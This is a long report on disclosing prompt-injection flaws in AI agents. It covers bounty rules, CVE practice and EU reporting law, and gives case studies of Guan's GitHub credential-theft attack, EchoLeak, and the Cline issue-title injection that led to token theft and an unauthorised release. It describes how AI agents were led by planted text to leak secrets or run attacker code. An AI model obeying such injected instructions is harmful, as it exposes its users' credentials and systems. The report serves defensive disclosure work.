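The researcher whose newsletter worked six times in ten has an interval from 31 to 83 per cent, so her result is weak evidence of whether she meets the rule. Twenty trials may not be enough either. A payload with a true rate of 70 per cent would reach 15 successes in 20 only about 42 per cent of the time, but would almost always reach 60 in 100. OpenAI doesn't require this level of proof, but having it reduces the finder's risk of a disappointing retest.

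### What the threshold screens out

A payload that works one time in ten falls far short of the success rate OpenAI requires. Yet an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which is serious when one success is enough to steal a password.

The rule does make a fix easier to test. If a payload used to work half the time, five failures in a row after a change are fairly good evidence that the change helped, because the chance of that happening without any improvement is about 3 per cent. If the payload used to work only 5 per cent of the time, engineers would need 59 failures in a row to get that chance below 5 per cent. A script could often run those trials easily, but they would take longer for a slow browser task or one that needs a person to approve each step.

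The threshold also filters out flukes, but a finder could rule those out by running more trials. Ten successes in 100 trials give a Wilson interval of roughly 6 to 17 per cent, so the attack is clearly real even though it usually fails. A programme could accept that evidence and adjust the payment for severity. The current rule is a reasonable way to limit OpenAI's workload, but it measures danger poorly.

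A finder whose payload falls below the threshold may still be paid. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they provide a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The programme's stated goal is to reward bug fixes, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. A report on a payload that works 10 per cent of the time would therefore be stronger if it named the permission or missing approval step that allowed the harm.

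### Secrecy terms and safe harbour

Researchers who accept a bounty usually give up some control over publication. Under terms updated on November 20, 2026, Microsoft requires researchers to keep bounty submissions confidential until it has fixed the flaw, and forbids them from including the details in a paper under review or a conference submission. After the fix, they can describe the work in general terms but must hold back detailed exploit code for another 30 days. A researcher who at any point sets a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty.

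These terms work for an application flaw that Microsoft can repair on a definite date. They are harder to apply to a model's general tendency to obey injected text, which Microsoft may never declare fixed. A researcher who followed Project Zero's example and published at 90 days would lose the bounty. Microsoft lets researchers opt out of the bounty programme by email, and anyone who cares more about a deadline than a payment should consider doing so before submitting a report.

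Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it has given them written permission. It refers them to HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty, for general disclosure guidelines, but sets no disclosure date of its own. This is less generous to finders than the fixed deadlines Anthropic sets when it reports flaws to others. Anthropic does promise never to restrict reports of similar flaws to other companies, which matters to anyone whose technique works on several assistants.

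OpenAI's original 2023 bounty rules also made researchers wait for permission to disclose vulnerabilities. Permission typically came within 90 days of the report, according to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. SecurityWeek reported that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the current security programme's rules, with some additions.

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action or impose account penalties against researchers who follow stated rules. Microsoft's covers accidental and good-faith violations of its bounty terms. It also treats research within those terms as authorised under the main US computer crime law, and waives conflicting restrictions in Microsoft's other policies. Anthropic promises not to take legal action but reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith. Its promise doesn't mention account suspensions.

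Neither company can authorize tests of anyone else's services, and this is a particular problem with agents because a single test may involve several companies. The test newsletter might pass through one firm's mail server, reach an assistant made by a second and trigger a tool run by a third. OpenAI tells researchers to respect third parties' terms when they test connections made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside tools. The safest test uses invented data and the researcher's own accounts, and gives the agent no access to any real person's mail.

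Researchers have complained that these protections leave out much AI research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety work by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban can stop the work as effectively as a lawsuit, because a researcher who loses access to the model can't test it.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement of authorisation and legal protection that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it builds partly on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking charges over good-faith security research, and extends the idea to unintended behaviour and outputs. The framework applies only where a company has adopted it, so researchers still have to check each programme's terms. For borderline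 cases, HackerOne recommends asking the company before testing.

### How common such programmes are

The office manager's assistant may come from a much smaller company with no bounty. Piao and colleagues identified 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36 per cent. About 40 per cent ran paid bounties, 16 per cent had a formal programme without payment, and most of the rest offered only a contact address.

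The team sorted the relevant policy passages by topic. To check the method, two members independently classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent of the full sample, mentioned AI risks. The next table shows how often policies explicitly put each problem in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
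| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from very few policies. The 71 per cent for prompt injection is ten of only 14 policies, and doesn't cover the other 250 companies. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI terms in its policy but had patched a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code. The study also covered policies only up to August 2025, before OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty, and couldn't include private programmes.

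Large model developers were easier to report to than most vendors. Only 8 per cent of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. But a model developer can't remove an unsafe permission from another company's assistant. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward reports about the underlying model or tell researchers which model they use. If the application maker has no channel, a finder can ask CERT/CC to pass the report on.

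### Why vendors turn reports away

In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, eight vendors excluded AI problems with no demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible.

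Google's first reason doesn't apply to indirect injection, which harms someone other than the attacker. Its second could apply to both direct and indirect injection. It is a fair reason not to pay for each new string, but a weaker one for refusing reports altogether, since a vendor that can't prevent an attack may still be able to limit its effects.

Google accepts this distinction elsewhere. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protection against exploitation at scale. Such a programme can reward a useful report without promising to eliminate the problem.

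Piao and colleagues argue that vendors who describe a problem as inherent appear to be selling products they acknowledge they can't directly fix. They want vendors to track these problems and share data, though they don't demand bounties for every harmful answer. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the public AI incidents in their comparison, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably exaggerates the share of highly visible problems.

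### Selling an attack through 0DIN

A researcher whose jailbreak falls outside a vendor's programme may be able to sell it to 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla founded in 2024. 0DIN buys attacks on many companies' models and coordinates their disclosure. Its *Bug Bounty Program* lists payments of $500, $2,500, $5,000 and $15,000, depending on severity. 0DIN's terms include a step for agreeing on an abstract and a likely price range.

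0DIN then publishes part of the finding and sells access to the rest. For example, 0DIN's *X.ai Grok 2/3 Guardrail Jailbreak via "Chaotic Formatting" Tactic* gives the public a short summary, the affected models, a severity rating and the general types of trick used. Subscribers to the company's threat feed can get the full prompts, variants and signatures for detecting the attack. The page lists July 21, 2025 as the date of disclosure, presumably to the vendor, and July 10, 2026 as the date of publication.

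Under this arrangement, researchers get paid for work that many vendors won't buy, and paying defenders get the exact text they need to test their systems. But academics and small companies may not be able to afford a subscription, and they can't reproduce the result from a public summary. The business also depends on keeping the prompts scarce, which gives 0DIN a reason to withhold them after the risk has passed. The risk of misuse depends on how carefully 0DIN screens subscribers, since an attacker with a subscription would receive working prompts too.

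0DIN released its scanning tool as open source, with 179 tests from the wider community and six from its own bounty programme, according to daily.dev's *0DIN is open sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*.

### Reports written by AI

AI tools let people produce plausible vulnerability reports much faster than vendors can check them. Most of the evidence of the effect on triage (the sorting and checking of incoming reports) is indirect and comes from changes in vendors' rules. Anthropic now reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI, and requires researchers to validate each flaw and supply a working proof of concept. Microsoft can suspend people who send many reports that no human has validated. Neither company publishes figures with these rules showing how many bad reports it receives or how much they delay good ones.

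HackerOne has also changed its code of conduct to cover AI tools. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the maker of an automated testing tool, calls this the first major response by a bounty platform. It argues that, besides finding real bugs, such a tool must now follow written conduct rules and avoid spoiling a programme for later researchers. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) raised the standard for quality and novelty in Firefox reports, but it cites a changing threat landscape, which could mean things other than AI-written reports.

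Anthropic's bug-hunting offers a model for researchers who use AI. Claude searches open-source software for vulnerabilities, and outside security firms help check its findings and notify the software's maintainers, according to Anthropic's dashboard of November 2026. In a similar check for a prompt injection, a person would rerun the attack in a fresh account and confirm from the tool log that the harmful action took place. AI can still do the tedious work, such as running 100 trials instead of 20.

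## After the report: fixes, public advisories and deadlines

A vendor that receives a valid report can change the application, add a filter, retrain the model, edit the documentation or decline to act. The finder often gets only a short message saying the report has been resolved, which could mean any of these. She can learn more by retesting if she kept the payload, the logs and the trial counts from her report.

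| Vendor's response | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the application | Ask the agent directly, as its user, to take the harmful action, and see whether the program stops it | Another tool that reaches the same data |
| Adds a filter | Run the original payload, then a dozen rewordings | Rewordings the finder didn't think of |
| Retrains the model | Repeat the original trials with the same settings and request | A success rate too low to show up in the sample |
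| Edits the documentation | Install a fresh copy with default settings and run the payload again | Whether existing users ever saw the edit |
| Declines | Ask whether the vendor couldn't reproduce the attack, already knew of it or considers it intended behaviour | Work the vendor is doing privately |

The direct request is useful because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the program blocks the action even when the user asks for it, no payload can trigger that action through the same tool. If the rule applies only when the agent has read outside content, the finder would have to include some in the test.

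Retraining is harder to check, because a run of failures never proves that the success rate is zero. If the payload fails in all n trials after the fix, the highest success rate p compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3 ÷ n. Twenty straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 per cent, and lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300. For the newsletter that worked 15 times in 20, twenty straight failures would show that the fix reduced the success rate, but not that it eliminated the vulnerability.

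### Guan's attack on three GitHub agents

The security researcher Aonan Guan got three different responses to one attack pattern. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where developers store code and discuss changes to it. Its GitHub Actions service runs programs automatically when, for example, someone opens an issue or proposes a change (a pull request). Many projects use it to run AI agents and give those agents secrets, such as the key that model usage is billed to and a token that allows edits to the project.

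*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes agents that read text from strangers while running tools in the same environment as the project's credentials. An attacker could put instructions in a pull request or issue, and the agent would publish the credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. In two of the three cases, nobody at the project had to do anything. In the third, someone had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent, but the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

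Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in proposed code changes, and reported the attack in October 2025. His first demonstration ran only a harmless command. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal keys and tokens, and that Guan showed it could. Anthropic then raised the attack's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 on the ten-point CVSS scale and paid him $100 in November. He and researchers at Johns Hopkins University confirmed that the attack pattern also worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

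| Vendor | Bounty | What the vendor did | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Broad access to other tools |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's standing prompt | The same tools |
| GitHub | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | The design that exposed the secrets |

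The Next Web described Google's payment as undisclosed, but both Guan and Lyons give the figure.

GitHub at first closed the report as "informative", meaning it needed no action. It called the problem a known issue without significant security risk, and said it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with evidence from GitHub's own code that the company had built a filter specifically to keep such secrets away from the agent's commands. This was a better reply than another demonstration, because it shifted the dispute from whether the risk was acceptable to whether an existing defence worked. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026, but still called the flaw an architectural limitation it had already identified.

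When Guan published the findings on April 15, 2026, none of the three vendors had issued an advisory or a CVE, and none answered Lyons's questions. Guan told her that some users had set their projects to keep using a vulnerable version and might never learn that they were exposed.

GitHub by default withholds secrets when a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of a project, so not every project that used these agents was at risk. But some projects override this default, and anyone with a GitHub account could steal their credentials. Guan demonstrated the attack and reported no real victims, but the owners of those projects still needed to know about the risk.

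Anthropic's documentation now says that the tool isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. It also recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on outsiders' contributions. The advice is sound for new users, but someone who installed the tool a year ago has little reason to reread the installation instructions.

The repairs were also narrow. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said the attack on Anthropic's tool still worked in principle with a different payload, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. Microsoft later found another way to reach secrets through a related product, Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands and removed secrets from its environment, but the tool that reads files ran without that protection.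 Microsoft reported this on April 29, 2026, and by May 5 Anthropic had blocked access to sensitive system files.

The fix was fast, but it again blocked only particular routes. Guan instead recommends that developers list the few tools an agent needs and refuse it everything else. Researchers have kept finding flaws of this kind. In August 2026 the security company Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could reach through a single GitHub issue (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*).

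### When a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign CVE IDs, each within a stated scope. Large vendors are often the CNAs for their own products. Google, Microsoft and GitHub already had this role when Guan reported to them. Anthropic received it on July 28, 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. Before then, Anthropic needed another CNA to assign an ID.

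A finder can also request an ID. She normally starts with the authority whose scope covers the product. If no authority covers it, or if she disputes the authority's decision, she would go to a higher-level authority in the programme.

The CVE Program rewrote its criteria for assigning IDs in 2024. Under the main test, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*, a numbering authority should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is or will be public. Another rule recommends an ID and public disclosure if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. An authority may not refuse an ID solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. The latest edition, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25.

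By these criteria, there was a strong case for assigning a CVE to the flaw Guan found in Anthropic's tool. Anthropic scored the flaw 9.4, which is critical, and asked users in its new documentation to change a setting. The argument against a CVE is that Anthropic never designed the tool to withstand prompt injection, so anyone who ran it on strangers' pull requests was using it outside its intended conditions. That argument would be more convincing if the warning had come before Guan's report, and it is hard to reconcile with the critical score.

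It is also hard in practice to decide which version to call fixed. Scanners compare a user's version number with the range in the CVE record. If the record gave the version that blocked one command as the fix, scanners would stop warning people whose agents still had most of the same weakness. Anthropic could have avoided this with a CVE for the specific credential exposure and a separate advisory stating that no version was safe to use on untrusted contributions.

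The same difficulty explains why CVEs fit applications better than models, which have no patched version that is immune to injection. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes this position, and a working group of the CVE Program seems to be moving toward the same view. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group drafted a playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get a CVE ID, and found that most problems arise in applications.

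Vendors have issued CVEs for flaws that an attacker reaches through a prompt when a new version fixes the problem. GCVE lists an August 2026 flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a software package for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step that asks a person for consent before running code, and users had to upgrade to version 0.8.5. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code that let an attacker run code if they could get untrusted text into the agent's context. In practice that is a prompt injection combined with an application flaw, as in Guan's case, but here the public got a CVE, a description and advice on updating.

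### Fixes on a server and fixes users must install

When a vendor fixes a service on its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once, but a fix to installed software protects only users who have updated. According to the advisory for CVE-2025-66032, Claude Code users with automatic updates already had the fix, while those who updated manually had to install it.

Projects that use GitHub Actions specify which version of each tool to run. Security guides, including GitHub's own, recommend pinning an exact version so that a project won't automatically run malicious code if an attacker takes over the tool. But a team that follows this advice also stops receiving security fixes until someone updates the pinned version. An unannounced fix therefore misses some of the most security-conscious users, and a CVE is one of the few signals that would reach them automatically.

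Guan's point about pinned versions applies to Anthropic's and Google's tools, but less to GitHub's Copilot Agent, which runs on GitHub's infrastructure. Guan still advised Copilot's customers to check issues they had already assigned to the agent for hidden text. A fix on the server doesn't invalidate credentials that an attacker has already copied.

Microsoft handled EchoLeak, a flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, much more openly. The security company Aim Labs showed that an attacker could email someone a payload and receive private data when Copilot retrieved the email while answering an unrelated question. The victim didn't have to click anything. Although Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and told customers they didn't need to act, it published CVE-2025-32711 with a critical rating in June 2025.

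Microsoft issued a CVE for EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to install. Its subsidiary GitHub issued none for the exposure in Copilot Agent, which gave customers reason to check their records. The two companies probably classified the problems differently. EchoLeak was a specific path for stolen data that Microsoft could close, while GitHub regarded the Copilot Agent exposure as a known consequence of its design. The distinction matters little to customers, because either flaw could leak secrets.

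Some cloud providers routinely issue such notices. SecurityWeek reported that Google Cloud would assign CVEs to critical flaws even when customers don't need to do anything, and would tag the affected product as an exclusively hosted service. Security teams that see the tag can check their logs right away instead of looking for a patch.

A CVE can also exist and still fail to reach the people affected. Claude Code has a network sandbox, a barrier that limits which internet addresses the agent can contact. In one version, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025, and the flaw received CVE-2025-66479, but the record names an underlying software library instead of Claude Code. Guan complained in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists. (SecurityWeek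 credits the discovery to a different researcher, while The Register's *Even Claude agrees* credits Guan.)

Guan reported a second way past the sandbox on April 3, 2026, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found the flaw, published a fix in the library's public code on March 27 and shipped it in Claude Code on March 31. If those dates are right, the company was quick and Guan had no claim to a bounty. His other complaint, that he found neither a CVE nor a mention in the release notes, still stands. A change in public code is a poor way to warn users, and it can help attackers, who have more reason than most customers to read the code.

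### Deadlines when the fix is partial or the vendor is silent

Ninety days is still the most familiar deadline, although Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening theirs. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, uses it in Zenity's *Coordinated Disclosure Policy*:

1. Zenity sends the vendor a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and a timeline for publication. It won't use a reporting channel that requires confidentiality, which rules out many bounty programmes.
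2. If the vendor hasn't acknowledged the report after 15 days, Zenity tries again.
3. If the vendor replies within 30 days, the two set up a confidential channel for technical details such as proof-of-concept code.
4. Zenity may publish after 90 days or when a fix comes out, whichever is earlier. It can grant an extension, or depart from the schedule if it thinks users' interests require this or the vendor is acting in bad faith.
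5. If the vendor never responds or doesn't address the flaw, Zenity publishes along with a summary of its attempts to make contact.

The policy was written for agents, and most of it suits them. Its weak point is publication as soon as a fix is out. All customers of a service like Microsoft 365 Copilot have the fix by then, but almost nobody using a tool pinned to a specific version does. For pinned tools, a finder should allow some time for installation and press the vendor to publish an advisory the day the fix is released.

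Mindgard, another AI security company, stayed close to the 90-day custom. Its *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) describes how instructions in a source code file could make the coding agent Cline send a user's secret keys to an attacker, using a command that Cline classified as safe and ran without asking. Mindgard found the flaw on August 24, 2025, told the vendor on August 27 and published 83 days later, on November 18. The notice lists no fixed version, so Cline users couldn't tell from it whether updating would help. Cline also did not answer later reports from the researcher Adnan Khan.

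#### One technique, several vendors

Guan waited at least 166 days after reporting to Anthropic before he published, almost twice the customary period. He had a reason to wait, because GitHub didn't finish its part until March, and publishing when Anthropic finished in November would have shown attackers how to approach the other two agents. But the delay also left users of Anthropic's tool without a public warning for about five months after the company changed it.

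Disclosure deadlines can conflict when one attack affects several products, as a hypothetical schedule shows. The researcher whose newsletter pattern works on three email assistants tells the first maker on day 0, but needs until day 40 to confirm the attack on the other two assistants and report it to their makers. If he publishes on day 90, those two makers have had only 50 days. If he gives every maker 90 days, he publishes on day 130, and the first maker's customers wait an extra 40 days. He can avoid most of this by testing the rival products before he reports to anyone, then giving all the makers the same date. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help when one person can't contact all the makers.

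If a flaw is too dangerous to leave undisclosed during those tests, the first vendor can publish a limited advisory that names the affected versions and the setting to change. Anthropic's documentation warned against untrusted pull requests without describing Guan's attack, so a useful notice was possible in November without exposing Google or GitHub. Attackers could still get some idea of where to look from such an advisory, but much less than from a full account.

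#### When the vendor says no

A vendor that declares a report harmless has little basis for asking the finder to keep it secret. Customers may still be at risk if the vendor is wrong, so the finder should respond once to the vendor's reason for rejecting the report before publishing. If the vendor couldn't reproduce the attack, she can send more trials and the exact settings. If it said the behaviour was intended, she can point to a defence that the attack defeats or a documented promise that it breaks, as Guan did with GitHub. She should also give a publication date and offer to include the vendor's response. Zenity makes that offer even to vendors that deny the finding is a vulnerability.

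A maker that doesn't reply deserves more patience, because a small one may have nobody reading the mailbox. Even willing recipients can fall behind. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of flaws that its models find in other people's software. Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers by November 2, they had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about 12 per cent, though some of the unpatched findings may be recent or mistaken.

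A finder who expects a dispute over dates could copy a precaution from the dashboard. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before it publishes the details, so that anyone can later check that the details match. The finder of a payload could likewise publish a hash of her report on the day she sends it. She should add some random characters to the text first, because otherwise someone could guess the text of a short report and confirm the guess against the hash.

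### What EU law now requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most of its other rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support open-source projects, must also report to the extent that they take part in developing the products, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

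The deadlines, as summarised in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Within a month |

*EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains that the reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports are not public advisories, but Article 14(8) of the Act separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and any steps they can take.

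A researcher's report doesn't normally trigger these duties. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith testing, so Guan's reports would have created no duty to notify even if the rules had been in force. A failed attack wouldn't be enough either. Microsoft saw strangers planting payloads in public GitHub projects, but believed that one of them was using a copy of a well-known project to test what worked, so there may have been no victim in that case.

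#### Whether the duties cover prompt injection

The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, but its definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include it. The definition covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and "susceptibility" is a good description of a model's tendency to follow instructions in untrusted text. It is less clear whether the agent counts as a product.

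The Act almost certainly covers an installed coding agent that its maker sells in the EU. It also covers processing on a manufacturer's servers if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so a model in a data centre can be covered as part of an installed application. An assistant that exists only as a website probably falls outside the Act, although other EU security law may apply to its operator. If the office manager's assistant is an app on her laptop and the rival's newsletter makes her miss the deadline, the assistant's maker would have a strong reason to report the incident within 24 hours of learning about it. The maker may have no duty under the Act if she uses the assistant only through a website.

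The deadline for the final report is also hard to apply to prompt injection. The report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, which is clear if the maker removes a permission. If the underlying problem is that the model sometimes follows injected text, there may never be a complete fix. The maker could treat a filter or a narrower permission as the corrective measure, but the Act doesn't specify how much of the risk the measure must remove. It is unclear whether a second successful payload exploits the same vulnerability or a new one. Regulators will probably have to decide these questions case by case.

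Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that, under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, manufacturers must report exploited flaws even in products they no longer support. A customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting period. A manufacturer that learns of attacks on a pinned version from two years ago therefore can't ignore them just because a newer version exists.

The reports will also create a collection of dangerous flaws that often have no fix yet. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, calls this collection an extraordinary target for attackers. The delegated act, a set of supplementary rules, lets authorities delay passing on a report in some circumstances. Attackers could use a leaked payload as it is, so a manufacturer should describe the attack in its early warning without attaching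 the payload.

The rules that start in December 2027 address Guan's complaint more directly. Once a security update is available, a manufacturer will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected product and advice on fixing it. If the risks of publishing immediately outweigh the benefits, it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. A vendor could then no longer fix a recognised vulnerability in a covered product without disclosing it. But it could still argue, as GitHub did, that the problem is a design limitation, and if it makes no specific fix, it has no update to announce.

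## What happened when attackers reused researchers' attacks

In January 2026, someone took a prompt injection that a researcher had been testing and used it against a real project. The researcher was still waiting for the vendor, Cline, to answer his report. Mindgard had written about Cline's coding agent two months earlier. The break-in led to an unauthorised release of Cline's software in February. The attack began 12 days before the publication of the blog post that some accounts say prompted it.

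### The Cline attack, day by day

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added a GitHub Actions workflow that had Anthropic's Claude analyse and respond to every new issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions and let Claude run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore open an issue whose title got Claude to run code of their choosing.

This workflow couldn't access Cline's publishing tokens, the credentials for releasing new versions of its software. But it shared a cache, files that GitHub keeps between runs to save time, with another workflow that built a test release every night and could access them. An attacker could leave altered files in the cache that would send out the tokens when the nightly workflow loaded them. The tokens for test releases also worked for ordinary releases of Cline, which had recently celebrated 5 million installs.

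The dates below come from Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), and *Clinejection* (2026) by Khan, who found the flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email. |
| January 2 | Khan's test attacks are visible in a public copy of Cline's project. |
| January 8 and 18 | Khan emails a Cline developer and messages the chief executive. Neither answers. |
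| January 28, 03:51 UTC | An unknown person opens an issue on the real project, with a payload copied from Khan's tests. |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly releases fail in a way that suggests someone has altered the cache. |
| February 7 | Khan tries once more and gets only a ticket number. |
| February 9 | Khan publishes. Cline removes the workflow within about 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens, but deletes the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. |
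| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline tokens. He passes this on to Cline. |
| February 11 | Cline replies that it has replaced every token and that users needn't do anything. |
| February 17, 11:26 UTC | Someone uses the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version on npm. |
| February 17, by 19:30 UTC | Cline releases a clean version, withdraws the other and revokes the right token. |

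The unauthorised version also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Everything else in the package matched the previous version. The Hacker News reported about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs judged the overall impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

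Cline's advisory also rated the incident as low severity. Bargury objected that no kind of breach is more serious. The low rating reflects what the package did, but Bargury was considering that the thief could have run any code on the computers of everyone who installed the update.

### Accounts that put the attack after publication

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. The unauthorised package did appear eight days after Khan's post, but it was the end of an attack that had started before the post, on January 28. Snyk's timeline also includes suspicious failures in the nightly releases before the post, but does not establish whether an attacker or another researcher caused them.

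Bargury also wondered at first whether this was full disclosure gone wrong. He then recovered the attacker's deleted issue from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and found that it was older than the post. Published timelines differ slightly, but the attack comes first on any of the dates given. Some accounts date the issue to January 27 because it appeared late that day in US Eastern time. Bargury's earlier note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, dates Khan's post to February 7 instead of February 9.

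Anyone who read Khan's post is very unlikely to have stolen the token separately. Stealing it required a nightly run, which started at around 02:00 UTC, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflow about half an hour after the post went up.

### Where Khan, Bargury and Cline differ

When Khan published, he already suspected that someone had broken in. He had been checking Cline's automated runs for signs of an attack and found a pattern of failures that matched the traces left by Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate cache attacks. He couldn't tell whether the intruder had entered through the issue workflow, and he also didn't know whether it was another researcher. In a later update, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stressed that he had run his tests on a copy of the project, not on Cline's repository.

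Khan confirmed to Bargury that the test copy had been public until recently. The attacker told Claude to install a helper package with the same invented name as in Khan's tests, whereas the sample title in Khan's blog post uses a different name. Even if two people thought of the same trick, they would be unlikely to invent the same package name. Bargury is highly confident that the attacker found the test copy, and thinks they probably did so by watching Khan's public activity.

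He also thinks the attacker was a bounty hunter giving a demonstration. The same account had just tried a different attack on a test project where the software company New Relic invites people to look for flaws, and the package it apparently then published was harmless. This is plausible, but a hunter could have proved the flaw existed by reporting the stolen token. Installing software on thousands of strangers' machines goes far beyond what bounty programmes usually allow. The anonymous message of February 10 could have been a warning or a boast.

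Cline's account focuses on its own handling of the incident. Cline accepts that it didn't act on the report until Khan published. It attributes the mistake with the token to staff checking an npm page that listed no active tokens for the organisation but didn't show the exposed one. Cline attributes the package only to "a third party". Khan presumes this was the person who carried out the earlier attack, and Bargury treats the two as the same person. They probably are, since the attack on the workflow is the only known way the token got out, but the thief could have passed it to someone else.

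### What each mistake contributed

| Factor | What it made possible | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cline's silence | The hole was still open 27 days after the report | Cline closes it before the attack |
| The public test copy | The attacker had a tested payload aimed at this project | A later attack, or none before the fix |
| The published cache tool | A quicker route from the issue workflow to the tokens | More work for the attacker at that stage |
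| The blog post | Cline's fix, and public knowledge of the flaw | The hole stays open for longer |
| The failed token change | A stolen token that still worked on February 17 | No package from that token |

Cline's silence did the most damage. Once Cline paid attention, it removed the workflow in half an hour, so it could have stopped the attack on any day before January 28. Willison (2026) also blamed Cline's slow response to a responsibly disclosed report.

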